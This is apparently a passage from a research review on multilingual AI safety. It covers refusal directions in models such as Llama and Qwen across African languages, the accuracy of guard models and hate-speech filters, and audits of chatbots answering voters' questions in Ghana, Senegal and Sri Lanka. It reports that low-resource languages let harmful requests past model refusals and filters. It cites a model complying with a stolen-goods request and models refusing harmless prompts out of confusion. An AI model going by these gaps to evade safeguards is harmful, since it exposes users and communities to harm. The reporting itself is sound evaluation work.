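The result also depends on which layer researchers measure. At layer 30, where Ivanova compared the languages, the Bashkir direction was almost at a right angle to the English one, meaning the two had almost no similarity there. Bashkir's similarity to English peaked at about layers 35 to 40, and Tajik's at about layers 20 to 25. Comparing languages at a single layer can therefore miss a signal that is present elsewhere in the model.

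### Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) presents the strongest challenge to a universal refusal direction. It introduces LoDNA, a dataset based on Do-Not-Answer, an English collection of requests that a model should decline. Native speakers of Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili corrected Google Translate's versions of the requests to produce literal prompts, then rewrote each one as a localised prompt. For example, in a Swahili request for help to open a fake bank account, the literal prompt uses *bandia* for "fake", while the localised one uses *feki*, a borrowing from English.

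The pairs help to show why a model misses harm. If it detected the harm in literal prompts but not in localised ones, the problem would be the cultural wording. If it detected the harm in neither, the problem would be how the model handles the language itself.

Oppong and colleagues calculated the English refusal direction and then the matching difference between harmful and harmless prompts in each African language. Their main measure is the share of the English direction that survives in the other language:

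retained component = (English direction · other language's difference) ÷ (English direction · English direction) × 100

The dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding up the results, which gives their dot product. At layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B, the dot product of the English direction with itself is 17.32, and its dot product with the literal Swahili difference is 4.73. The retained component is therefore 4.73 ÷ 17.32, or 27%. For Hausa, the researchers recalculated the English figure as 15.23, so the retained component is −0.24 ÷ 15.23, or −1.6%. The negative value means that harmful Hausa prompts scored slightly lower along the English direction, on average, than harmless ones.

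Even the 27% for Swahili is a loose match. The Swahili difference is about 59% as long as the English direction and points some 62 degrees away from it. The other results are much lower:

| Model | Twi | Hausa | Amharic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, literal | 5.8% | −1.6% | −7.4% | 27.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, localised | 4.9% | −3.7% | −7.6% | 27.7% |
| Mistral 7B, literal | 3.7% | −0.6% | 2.1% | −7.4% |
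| Mistral 7B, localised | 2.4% | −2.9% | 1.9% | −7.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, literal | 8.6% | 1.0% | −1.2% | −1.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, localised | 6.6% | −2.2% | 0.5% | −2.3% |

Localising lowered the retained component in 10 of the 12 pairs, but never by more than about three percentage points. Nearly all of the loss was already present with the literal prompts, so cultural wording explains little of it. LoDNA may understate the effect of culture, because its localised prompts mostly rephrase the original English request as a speaker would put it. Rewriting can also change the request by accident. An English question about whether American Indians are genetically less capable became, in the localised Hausa version, a question about people from India who were born in America.

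Oppong and colleagues infer that the models represent the harmful concepts but do not pass them on to the mechanism that produces refusals. They call their evidence correlational because they did not change the models' internal states and observe the effect.

The harmless English prompts came from a prompt-safety dataset, the Twi ones from a collection of parallel English and Twi sentences, and the rest from general instruction datasets. The harmful and harmless Twi prompts therefore differ in harmfulness and also in whatever else distinguishes a question from a sentence in a translation corpus. These other differences could make the measured Twi direction diverge from the English one even if the model detected harm equally well in both languages.

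Oppong and colleagues also don't compare their results with a language in which the models refuse well, so a reader can't tell whether 6% or 27% is unusually low. They write that no suitable language exists for models of this size, but Arabic looks like a candidate, since Llama 3.1 8B complied with only 6.1% of harmful Arabic requests in tests by Wang and colleagues.

The link to behaviour is also weak. Oppong and colleagues estimated how likely each model was to begin its answer with a standard refusal, such as "I'm sorry" or the Swahili *Samahani*. The probability averaged about 1% for both kinds of prompt. It was highest in Hausa (3.6% for literal prompts), even though Hausa had some of the lowest retained components, and was 0.2% in Swahili. The measure also misses refusals that begin with phrases outside its list. In one of the paper's examples, Llama refuses the request about the fake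 bank account with *Sina uwezo* ("I am not able"), which would count only if the list included it.

The sample answers suggest that some failures happen before the model gets as far as recognizing harm. Qwen answered a Twi prompt in French, explaining that the question seemed to be in Wolof. In Amharic, the models often repeated the prompt or produced strings that are not words. Oppong and colleagues suspect that badly fragmented tokens also distort the internal measurements. They present a Swahili answer from Mistral as a clear case of a model that understood a request and complied. The user had asked for a buyer for stolen goods, and Mistral promised one and began a list whose first entry was "goods". The reviewer of that answer, however, noted only "limited understanding".

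### A signal that is readable but too weak

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) reached a more hopeful conclusion about two of the same languages. They extended the prompts of Wang and colleagues to 23 languages, including Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba, and calculated one direction from ten well-resourced languages. They checked whether harmful prompts in the other languages scored higher along this direction than harmless ones. They measured this with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Most languages scored above 0.85, and even the weakest low-resource results were far above 0.5.

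Yet three models refused, on average, 88% of harmful requests in well-resourced languages but only 44% in low-resource ones. This happens because harmful prompts score lower in low-resource languages. In the two-number example, suppose a model refuses whenever the first number is above 4. If harmful Swahili prompts average 3 and harmless ones average 0, the score still separates the two groups, but most of the harmful prompts fall below the threshold. When Aziz and colleagues pushed Qwen's states along the direction, refusals recovered in low-resource languages, but this took a stronger push than in well-resourced ones. That may be why a fixed push went only halfway in Tajik.

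This conflicts with the retained components for the same models. In Qwen2.5-7B, Oppong and colleagues found that harmful Swahili prompts scored slightly lower than harmless ones along the English direction, but Aziz and colleagues found that they scored clearly higher one layer away. Both results are for Swahili, so language can't explain the difference. The most likely cause is the choice of prompts, because Aziz and colleagues used translations of the same harmless prompts in every language, which removes the mismatch in the LoDNA comparison.

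The refusal rates that Aziz and colleagues measured only partly track the retained component. Llama refused more harmful requests in Swahili (39%) than in Amharic (10%), and its retained component was also higher in Swahili (27%, against −7% in Amharic). Qwen also refused more in Swahili (23%) than in Amharic (4%), although its retained components for the two languages were almost identical.

Detecting harm in a model's internal states is not always enough to make the model refuse. Aziz and colleagues also trained a small classifier on these states and had it push a state towards refusal whenever it judged a prompt harmful. In Amharic, it correctly flagged 84% of the harmful prompts given to Qwen, but more than half of all the harmful prompts were flagged and still not refused after the push. In Gemma, by contrast, the classifier had missed 94% of the harmful prompts that the model still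 did not refuse. The process leading from request to refusal seems to fail at different points in different models, so the term "action failures" oversimplifies the problem.

Some refusals in low-resource languages also have little to do with harm. Qwen refused 43.5% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 39.8% of harmless ones, which looks more like confusion than caution. Measured refusal rates also depend on which model labels the responses. On the same Yoruba prompts, Gemma refused 67% of harmful requests according to Aziz and colleagues' GPT-4o-mini labels, while Wang and colleagues' WildGuard labels imply a rate of 43%. Aziz and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini tended to count too many answers as refusals compared with human judges.

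### Easy and hard harmless prompts

The high AUC figures depend on an easy comparison. The harmful prompts in these tests are openly criminal and the harmless ones are everyday instructions, so a model could tell them apart by vocabulary. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, repeated the test with prompts from XSTest, a set in which the harmless requests borrow the wording of harmful ones. A question about how to kill a computer process is of this kind. They trained a classifier on the English states of Qwen2.5-7B and applied it, unchanged, to nine other languages. These are the AUC scores for English and five of them:

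| Language | Easy harmless prompts | Hard harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

The signal looks intact in every language when the prompts are easy. On hard prompts, it persists in French, weakens in Swahili and Telugu, and is barely better than chance in Amharic. A second model, Aya Expanse 8B, showed much the same pattern.

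Poor translation is unlikely to explain the whole drop in AUC. Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and scored their similarity to the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese scored almost the same, but the AUC fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. This doesn't rule translation out, because the harmlessness of an XSTest prompt often depends on one or two words, and mistranslating them would barely change a similarity score for the whole sentence.

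Splitting words into many tokens may also weaken refusal. Qwen needs about eight tokens in Telugu for each English word, and about one in Mandarin. Across the nine languages, AUC tended to fall further in those that needed more tokens, but Hindi needs slightly more than Amharic and its AUC fell far less. Once Balani and Panda controlled for both translation quality and token counts, the effect of a language's resource level was no longer statistically significant. Nine languages are too few to separate causes that tend to occur together.

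These results partly reconcile the two camps. Wang and colleagues studied mostly languages with plenty of text, where the English direction works well, with Yoruba the one clear exception. Oppong and colleagues studied only low-resource languages and used a measure that probably exaggerates the loss. Between these two groups of languages, the English direction gradually becomes less effective. In a language such as Swahili, it still detects blatant harm, but often too weakly to trigger a refusal, and it is much less reliable when harmful and harmless requests look alike. Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, found a similar gradient by tracing the connections between layers that are active when a model refuses. Both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B gave fewer harmful answers in languages that shared more of these connections with English.

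The steepness of the gradient depends heavily on the model. In tests by Aziz and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B refused 86% of harmful Swahili requests, while Qwen2.5-7B, a model of nearly the same size, refused 23%. A language's share of the web therefore does not determine how safe a model will be in that language. These comparisons of the refusal direction across languages used small models with roughly 7 to 14 billion weights, most of them from 2024. Outsiders cannot read the internal states of the much larger models behind commercial chatbots, so it is an open question whether the same weakening occurs in them.

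For elections, the hard comparison is more relevant because a false polling notice uses the same words as a true one. Aziz and colleagues also tested their classifiers on harmful requests in Indonesian and related languages, many written or edited by native speakers. False or misleading information was among the kinds of harm that caused most of the errors, because requests for it are less blunt than requests for a weapon.

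## Automated filters on African, Asian and mixed-language text

Filters check text separately from the model or person that produced it, so a good filter could catch a harmful answer in Twi that a chatbot should have refused to give. But filters are limited by the same shortage of data as chatbots. On social media, they also have to process slang, mixed languages and improvised spelling. In tests published in 2026, most guard models did worse in African languages than in English, and the one model with no gap did badly in both.

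### How a filter decides

A platform that keeps separate word lists or classifiers for each language first has to identify the language of a post. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) cites results in which GPT-4o identified African languages with 80% accuracy, compared with 98% for the languages of western, northern and southern Europe. *Language Diversity* (Ajayi, Umwari and colleagues, 2025) found that language detectors were almost perfect on news articles in Yoruba, Kinyarwanda and Amharic but struggled with Reddit posts that switched between languages. In *RideKE* (2025), a dataset of Kenyan tweets, a detector labelled 3,288 tweets as Indonesian and only 624 as Swahili. Most of the "Indonesian" tweets were probably in Swahili or Sheng, a Kenyan slang that mixes Swahili and English, and a Swahili filter relying on these labels would never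 have received them.

The simplest filter is a keyword list, which flags any post containing a listed word. It needs no training data, but someone has to know the current insults in each language and their various spellings. It also flags a listed word regardless of context. *AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of *aboki*, which means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south.

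Developers usually build a classifier by taking a model already trained on text in many languages and training it further on labelled posts. The classifier gives each new post a score, and the platform removes posts that score above a threshold it has chosen or sends them to a human reviewer. The right threshold can differ between languages. If harmless posts tend to score higher in Portuguese than in French, a single threshold will produce more false alarms in Portuguese and miss more hate in French.

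Some guard models, such as Llama Guard and PolyGuard, apply a fixed set of harm categories learned in training. Others, such as DynaGuard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, take a written policy along with each text, so an operator could add a rule about false polling dates the week before an election without retraining the model. The model then has to interpret both the text and the policy well enough to apply the policy to the text. This requires a lot of general training text in the language, and most African languages have little.

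### A Kenyan campaign word

The Swahili word *madoadoa* means dots or spots. In Kenyan politics, it can also mean people living in an area dominated by another ethnic group. The phrase *kuondoa madoadoa*, "removing the spots", was common during the violence after the December 2007 election, according to *Convicting Linturi will be a Sisyphean task*, an opinion article in the Nation. The article is about a senator who used the word *madoadoa* at a rally before the 2022 election. The Mozilla Foundation reported that TikTok videos from the 2022 election campaign also called some communities *madoadoa*, although TikTok bans hate speech.

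Suppose a filter receives two posts. One is *Nguo yake ina madoadoa*, "her dress has spots". The other mixes English and Swahili: *Before the election tuondoe madoadoa hapa*, "before the election, let's remove the spots here". The second is an ethnic threat in which the "spots" are people. A keyword list flags both posts if it includes *madoadoa* and passes both if it doesn't. A classifier trained on translated English hate speech would probably pass both, because a literal translation of the threat looks like advice about cleaning. A classifier trained on posts labelled by Kenyans could learn that the word is dangerous near "remove" and "election". A guard model with a fixed policy may have a category for ethnic threats, but it must also recognize that "spots" refers to people. A written policy can explain this, and a capable model could then tell the two posts apart.

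The explanation works only until people choose another word. Kenya's National Cohesion and Integration Commission (NCIC), a state body that works to prevent ethnic conflict, included *madoadoa* in its 2022 list, *Hatelex A Lexicon of Hate Speech Terms In Kenya*. It also lists *kwekwe* (weeds) and the English word "fumigation", which speakers use in much the same way. The NCIC warns in the list that people may stop using a word once it appears on a public list.

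The list would also make a poor keyword filter because some of its terms have harmless uses. NCIC explained in the Nation's *Explaining Hatelex, a lexicon of hate speech terms in Kenya* that *madoadoa* is harmless when it describes a dress. It also lists *Operation Linda Kura*, "secure the vote", because the phrase could encourage crowds to police polling stations, but a party could use the same words to recruit official election observers. The Conversation noted in a critique of the list that ordinary words and catchphrases can take on a different meaning during a campaign.

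In January 2024, Meta, which owns Facebook, added the Kikuyu word *tugeges* to its list of slurs for Swahili-speaking markets, defining it as a demeaning term for Kikuyu people. In February 2025, an automated system removed a Facebook comment that used the word to mock a politician's supporters, and Meta put a strike on the author's account. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, overturned the removal in *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur*, finding that many Kenyans now use the word for anyone who follows a politician blindly. The system had matched a Kikuyu word from a list for Swahili-speaking markets in an exchange that, the Board notes, was largely in English with some Swahili. Meta took the word off the list and restored the comment in July 2025. It plans to keep this automated detection of slurs running until Kenya's 2027 election.

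### Guard models in ten African languages

Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026), in *UbuntuGuard*, tested whether guard models could apply local rules in African languages. They started from questions that 155 experts had written to draw out bad answers from AI systems. The experts were in Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, South Africa and Uganda, and included health workers, teachers, religious leaders and lawyers. One question concerns a belief among young Nigerian smokers that their age protects them from harm.

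For each question, GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules about how an AI assistant in that country should respond. Two other models then wrote a pair of conversations, one where the assistant follows the rules and one where it breaks at least one. The researchers translated the rules and conversations with Google Translate into Akan, Ewe, Hausa, Igbo, Luganda, Nyanja, Swahili, Xhosa, Yoruba and Zulu. After discarding poor translations, they had 2,307 test conversations in these languages.

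They compared three conditions: everything in English, an African-language conversation with an English policy, and everything in the African language. The table gives the F1 scores of the eight guard models and of DeepSeek-3.1, a much larger general-purpose model.

| Model | Policy | All English | African conversation, English policy | All African |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | Written | 97 | 85 | 78 |
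| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | Written | 95 | 81 | 52 |
| DynaGuard 8B | Written | 82 | 68 | 75 |
| CultureGuard 8B | Fixed, multilingual | 87 | 70 | 67 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Fixed, multilingual | 64 | 30 | 42 |
| PolyGuard 7B | Fixed, multilingual | 58 | 61 | 61 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Fixed | 50 | 45 | 38 |
| NeMoGuard 8B | Fixed | 37 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 671B | General-purpose | 98 | 83 | 81 |

With everything in an African language, five of the eight guard models had a lower F1 score than a filter that flagged every conversation would get, and CultureGuard matched that score. Because the conversations come in pairs, about half of them should contain a violation. A filter that flagged them all would catch every violation, and half of its alarms would be correct, which gives an F1 of 67.

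Translating the policy as well as the conversation raised Qwen3Guard's score by 12 points and DynaGuard's by 8, but lowered the score of the larger gpt-oss-safeguard by 30. Abdullahi and colleagues suggest that intensive safety training had tied the larger model too closely to English patterns. However, the version without the extra safety training also fell, from 80 to 65, so that training can explain only part of the drop. Six of the seven general-purpose models did better with the policy left in English. An operator using a general-purpose model should probably write the rules in English even if the posts are in Hausa.

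PolyGuard has almost no language gap, mainly because it does so badly in English, so a small gap is not evidence that a filter works. It missed more violations in English than in translation, and Abdullahi and colleagues suspect that multilingual training weakened its English. Its fixed policy is a simpler explanation. For example, an assistant that wrongly reassures a young Nigerian smoker breaks the local rules, but its answer may not fit any of the broad categories of harm that PolyGuard learned, in which case the model would miss the violation in any language.

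With everything translated, the models that the researchers compared by language made errors on 24% of the Swahili conversations and 44% of the Nyanja ones, though there were only 39 Nyanja conversations. Guessing would give an error rate of about 50%. In English, politics and government had the highest error rate of any subject, but the difference was small (6.5%, against 5.3% for education).

The translations limit what the test can show. Native speakers checked samples in only four languages, with one person reading 20 conversations in each. Filtering by an automated quality score then left all 435 Swahili conversations but only 98 of the 388 in Igbo. Text that Google Translate handles well is probably easier for other AI models too, so the test may understate the gap in Igbo. Any remaining translation errors, however, would make a filter look worse than it is. Neither problem is unusual.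 *AprielGuard* (2025), which describes another guard model, extends its English tests to other languages entirely by machine translation.

*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) involved native speakers much more. The xAI model Grok 3 wrote scenarios set in particular African countries, and two safe and two unsafe requests for each scenario. Three people from the country labelled every request, and native speakers corrected the machine translations into ten languages, including Hausa, Twi, Wolof and Amharic. Nearly half of the guard models scored 53 or lower on a version of F1 that averages the results for safe and unsafe requests, where random guessing would score about 50. Llama Guard and WildGuard mostly missed harm, while the other guard models mostly flagged harmless requests.

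The general-purpose commercial models made far fewer errors of both kinds. This matches the UbuntuGuard results, where DeepSeek-3.1 scored highest when everything was in an African language. The best open model in Azime and colleagues' test, which scored 90.6, was also general-purpose, with 9 billion weights and extra training on African languages. Language ability seems to matter more here than specialised safety training. The researchers' own filter, with only 270 million weights, was competitive with a guard model more than 30 times its size, although it had the advantage of being trained on data produced in the same way as the test. Identifying the type of harm was much harder than detecting harm, and no model reached an F1 of 60 at the first task.

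### False alarms and missed hate

Averages like these can hide whether a filter's errors in a given language are harmless sentences flagged or hateful ones missed. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) measured both kinds of error in eleven languages, using test sentences that native speakers had written or checked. Some were harmless but resembled hate speech, for example because they quoted a hateful remark to condemn it. Others expressed hatred of a group without slurs or swearing. The study tested five open systems: a keyword list, a toxicity classifier, two sizes of Qwen3Guard, and PolyGuard.

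The study used AUC scores, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, to measure how well each system distinguished hateful sentences from harmless ones, and compared these scores with the accuracy of individual native speakers on the same sentences. The system was reliably worse than the native speakers in 51 of the 55 system-language pairs. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where native speakers had marked 55% of the supposedly harmless sentences as hateful.

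In nine of the languages, the larger Qwen3Guard had an average AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.65 for the smaller one. The gain was much smaller in Arabic, from 0.55 to 0.59, and there was none in Hindi typed in Latin letters, where both models scored 0.54. Native speakers scored 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in the romanised Hindi, so the sentences were clear enough to people. PolyGuard had the same AUC as the larger Qwen3Guard in both, even though the 17 languages it was trained on include Arabic and Hindi.

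| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% | 61% | 1% |
| Spanish | 31% | 9% | 64% | 4% |
| Portuguese | 26% | 12% | 64% | 4% |
| Mandarin | 23% | 24% | 61% | 6% |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% | 69% | 16% |
| Hindi (romanised) | 20% | 77% | 57% | 40% |

Both models missed far more hate in romanised Hindi, though they also flagged fewer harmless sentences in it than in any other language. Filters tend to let through text they can't interpret, harmful or not, so these would wrongly appear to treat Hindi speakers best if judged only on false alarms. The keyword list is the extreme case. Its Hindi entries are in Devanagari, the usual Hindi script, so it matched nothing in Latin letters, raising no false alarms and missing all of the hate.

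Other evaluations need the same caution. *IndicGuard* (2026) reports that its guard model for ten South Asian languages, including Tamil, wrongly flagged 0.00% of the harmless requests in XSTest. A filter that never flagged anything would get the same score. The paper also reports better overall results than CultureGuard, and that comparison is more informative.

PolyGuard flagged more harmless sentences in Arabic than in any other language, and it also missed far more hate there than in any other language except Hindi. Moving the threshold would reduce one error only by increasing the other. The toxicity classifier's typical score for a harmless sentence was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, so a single threshold of 0.5 missed 54% of the hate in French and 25% in Portuguese. Separate thresholds could remove part of that difference, but the classifier's accuracy was close to chance in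 every language. Its highest AUC was in romanised Hindi (0.64), so Latin script does not cause every system to fail.

Two of the three authors are executives at Tuteliq, a company that sells software for detecting harmful behaviour in online conversations, and the third is a senior adviser there. They argue that filters should classify messages by what they do instead of which words they contain. This is also the company's approach, and their experiment does not test whether it would work better. The error rates are easier to trust, because the researchers used public test sentences and open models and released their code. But the guard models were designed to check requests to chatbots, not hateful posts, and the harmless sentences were deliberately difficult, so PolyGuard would not flag as many as 69% of ordinary Arabic posts. All eleven languages have more data than Hausa or Twi, where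 the results could well be worse.

### Hate speech that native speakers labelled

The AfriHate dataset covers 15 African languages, including Hausa, Twi, Somali and Nigerian Pidgin. Native speakers sorted tweets from 2012 to 2023 into hateful, abusive and neutral. An African-language model that Muhammad and colleagues trained on these labels had an average F1 of about 78. GPT-4o averaged about 62 with instructions alone and about 71 after seeing 20 labelled examples. The averages conceal large differences in how well the models detected hateful tweets:

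| Language | Hateful tweets in the dataset | F1 on hate, trained model | F1 on hate, GPT-4o with 20 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 3,974 | 88 | 80 |
| Kinyarwanda | 1,268 | 79 | 82 |
| Twi | 443 | 60 | 54 |
| Somali | 388 | 33 | 45 |
| Hausa | 343 | 73 | 41 |
| Yoruba | 150 | 12 | 53 |
| Zulu | 147 | 80 | 68 |

More examples generally help, but the trained model scores 80 in Zulu and 12 in Yoruba, even though the two languages have almost the same number of examples. Yoruba hate speech may be harder to learn from so few examples because it is spread over ethnicity, politics, religion and other targets, while nearly all the Zulu hate speech targets ethnic groups. Neither the trained model nor GPT-4o is the safer choice for every language, since GPT-4o was much better in Yoruba and much worse in Hausa.

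How researchers collect the tweets also matters. For Twi, native speakers gathered them by hand, partly from accounts known for abuse, and only 180 of about 3,900 were neutral. The trained model's F1 on neutral Twi tweets was 40. A platform that used it could remove a lot of ordinary conversation. Muhammad and colleagues advise against using models built on their data for automated removal and want native or near-native speakers to check the results. AfriHate did not test English, so it shows how hard each language is for these models but doesn't measure the gap between those languages and English.

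The closest evidence on elections is *EkoHate* (Ilevbare, Alabi and colleagues, 2024), a study of 3,398 tweets about the three main candidates for governor of Lagos in 2023. About a quarter of the tweets mixed English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. A classifier trained on these tweets separated normal from offensive ones as well in mixed text (F1 of 95.4) as in English (94.7). It did worse in Pidgin (82.3), which made up only 7% of the data. Classifiers can therefore handle mixed text if their training data include it, but most filters have had little such training. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) notes that the work on PolyGuard and CultureGuard did not directly study Bengali written in Latin letters or mixed with English.

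The classifier's F1 fell to 69 in English and 64 in mixed text when it also had to separate hate from abuse and contempt. For example, it labelled the tweet "Leave Lagos and return to Anambra omo werey" as abuse, but the annotators had marked it as hate because it tells someone to go back to where they came from. *Omo werey* is a Yoruba insult meaning a mad person. Anambra is a mainly Igbo state in south-eastern Nigeria, and recognising the tweet as an ethnic attack requires that information.

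Classifiers trained on tweets from one country's election were poor at detecting hate in tweets from another's. One trained on tweets from the 2020 US election had an F1 of 61 for hate on similar American tweets but 34 on the Lagos tweets. One trained on the Lagos tweets had an F1 of 38 on the American tweets. The Lagos tweets are mostly in English, so much of this loss must come from differences in politics and labelling rather than language.

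All of these datasets contain far more hate than a platform normally carries. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) took random samples of the tweets posted on 21 September 2022 and found that only 0.7% were hateful on average. They scored filters by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a filter ranks hateful posts above the rest. Filters averaged 40 on existing research datasets but only 9.4 on the random tweets. Much of the low score on random tweets came from false alarms, because offensive tweets that weren't hateful were far more common than hateful ones.

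The best filters scored an average of 23 in five European languages and 9 in Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. English was an exception, with a best score of 10, about the same as Arabic and well below French (38) and Spanish (34). Among English-speaking countries, the best scores were 43 for India, 31 for Nigeria, 12 for the United States and 9 for Kenya. India scored highest partly because it had more hateful tweets, which makes a high score easier to reach. Only about 40 of Kenya's 20,000 tweets (0.2%) were hateful, so its score is very uncertain.

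Nigeria's result depended on which filter the researchers used. On the same Nigerian tweets, Perspective, a widely used toxicity filter, scored 9 and the best open model for Nigeria scored 31. The researchers could not find an open model for Kenya to compare with Perspective.

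## What chatbots tell voters in their own languages

When a voter asks a chatbot in Ga when the polls open, the risk is that the answer will be wrong. Model refusals and filters for harmful requests don't address this risk, because the question is harmless. Two other safeguards can: the chatbot can look up accurate information, or it can decline to answer and refer the voter to the election authority. In audits in Ghana, Senegal and Sri Lanka, both safeguards varied with the language, the country and especially the chatbot. Two of the four chatbots tested in Ghana did far worse in Ghanaian languages than in English, but in Sri Lanka the overall results were slightly better in Sinhala than in English.

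### Looking up an answer or declining to give one

A model's training data usually end months before an election, so questions about dates, deadlines and candidates often require a web search. The chatbot writes a search query, a search engine returns pages, and the model uses the relevant facts in them to write an answer. Each step can go wrong in a low-resource language. The model may misunderstand the question, the search may return only English pages, and the answer may be too garbled to follow.

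Chatbots are much more accurate about recent events when they can use search. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots on five-option questions about that day's news. Their accuracy was 89% to 97% with search and 51% to 61% without it, compared with 20% for guessing.

Companies can train a chatbot to decline election questions, or add a separate layer that blocks the answer and displays a fixed message. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, found signs in Copilot's web page that Microsoft had added such a layer in May 2024. Users whose questions triggered it saw a message saying that Copilot couldn't respond to the topic and suggesting Bing search. Unlike the refusal of a harmful request, this safeguard deliberately blocks innocent questions, because a confident wrong answer could make someone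 lose their vote.

### Ghana: from nine correct answers to none

Democracy Reporting International asked Claude, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini 11 questions between 11 and 17 November 2024, about three weeks before Ghana voted. The questions covered practical matters such as how to register, where to vote and whether Ghanaians abroad could vote by post. The chatbots gave 220 responses across English, Akan, Dagbani, Ewe and Ga. Of these, 24% were correct, 11% were partly correct, 46% were wrong and 19% were refusals to answer.

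Converting the published percentages into numbers of answers shows how differently the chatbots coped with the change of language:

| Chatbot | Correct in English | Correct in the four Ghanaian languages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6 of 11 | 22 of 44 |
| ChatGPT | 8 of 11 | 5 of 44 |
| Copilot | 6 of 11 | 5 of 44 |
| Gemini | 0 of 11 | 0 of 44 |
| All four | 20 of 44 (45%) | 32 of 176 (18%) |

These counts could be off by about one answer, since the published rates for ChatGPT add up to 102%, but the pattern is clear. ChatGPT was the best of the four chatbots in English but got only about one answer in nine right in the Ghanaian languages. This matters because ChatGPT seems to be the chatbot Ghanaians know best, although Democracy Reporting International had only anecdotal evidence for this.

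Claude got about half its answers right both in English and in the Ghanaian languages taken together, but its results varied widely between those languages. Of the 11 questions, it answered 9 correctly in Akan, 9 in Dagbani, 4 in Ewe and none in Ga. It answered 6 correctly in English, only three fewer than in Akan, a gap of 27 percentage points. Even if Claude got the same six right in both languages, the chance of all three extra correct answers being in Akan would be 1 in 8 if language made no difference. The audit therefore doesn't show that Claude was better in Akan than in English.

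The result in Ga is much harder to attribute to chance. The chatbots gave 20 correct answers in English and none to the same questions in Ga, the language of 7.4% of Ghanaians, most of them in and around the capital. The chatbots also wrote particularly poorly in Ga and Ewe, so part of the problem was probably that they could barely use these languages. The number of speakers doesn't explain the pattern well. Akan has almost three times as many speakers in Ghana as Dagbani, but Claude did equally well in both.

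The chatbots handled simple facts, such as the election date and voting hours, better than questions about registration rules or a possible second round. Their English answers rarely linked to a source, and their answers in the other languages almost never did. A Ga speaker who received a wrong answer therefore had no easy way to check it.

The grading scale had one level for answers that were "partially correct or incomplete" and a higher one for answers that were "correct but incomplete", so two graders could easily have put the same answer on different levels. It is also unclear from the overall results whether "correct but incomplete" answers counted as correct. These ambiguities could have changed individual scores, but they could not explain the failure in Ga.

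### Senegal and Sri Lanka: much smaller gaps

The Senegal audit, AfricTivistes' *AI continues to disinform users on electoral questions*, found that 41% of chatbot answers in French and 47% of those in Wolof were partly or completely wrong. Each of the five chatbots answered 14 questions per language, so these figures represent 29 and 33 answers out of 70. A difference of four answers could easily be chance.

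These error rates also exclude off-topic answers and refusals, which together made up 34% of all responses. AfricTivistes does not break that figure down by language. If the chatbots gave off-topic answers more often in Wolof, the real gap would be larger than six percentage points.

Only 30 of the 140 responses were fully correct. Copilot gave nine of them, ChatGPT-4o seven, and Claude and ChatGPT-4o mini six each. Gemini gave the other two and declined its remaining 26 questions. Claude's accuracy was 21%, compared with 51% in Ghana, so a chatbot that does best in one country is not necessarily a good choice in another.

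*Bots Do Lie* (AfricTivistes, 2025) found that none of the chatbots tested could take recent political developments in Senegal into account. If the later of the two reported test dates, April 2025, is right, this suggests that the information was available but the chatbots failed to find or use it.

In April 2025, researchers also tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and DeepSeek before Sri Lanka's first local elections in almost seven years. Democracy Reporting International's *Biased by Design* (2025) describes how each chatbot answered 16 questions about the electoral process in English, Sinhala and Tamil. That gave 64 responses in each language:

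| Language | Correct | Partly correct | False or misleading | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinhala | 46 (71.9%) | 7 | 11 | 0 |
| English | 44 (68.8%) | 4 | 14 | 2 |
| Tamil | 41 (64.1%) | 9 | 14 | 0 |

Only five correct answers separate Sinhala from Tamil, though Democracy Reporting International sees "a clear linguistic inequality" in these results. Four of the five may come from a single question. Asked in Tamil how to register to vote, all four chatbots correctly described the online process but also said voters could register at regional offices, which was not possible for these elections. Without that mistake, Tamil would have had 45 correct answers, one fewer than Sinhala.

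A shared mistake like this is still serious for voters, because someone who checked one chatbot's answer against another would have found the same wrong advice in both. The test doesn't show where the mistake came from, but the chatbots could have drawn on a common source, such as an outdated Tamil web page.

The choice of chatbot made more difference than the language. Gemini answered 37 of its 48 questions correctly and DeepSeek 27. All four chatbots failed when asked for the main candidates, often naming people from earlier elections. The Election Commission's website had no up-to-date list of candidates at the time, so a chatbot that searched it would not have found one, and more training in Sinhala or Tamil would not have fixed this.

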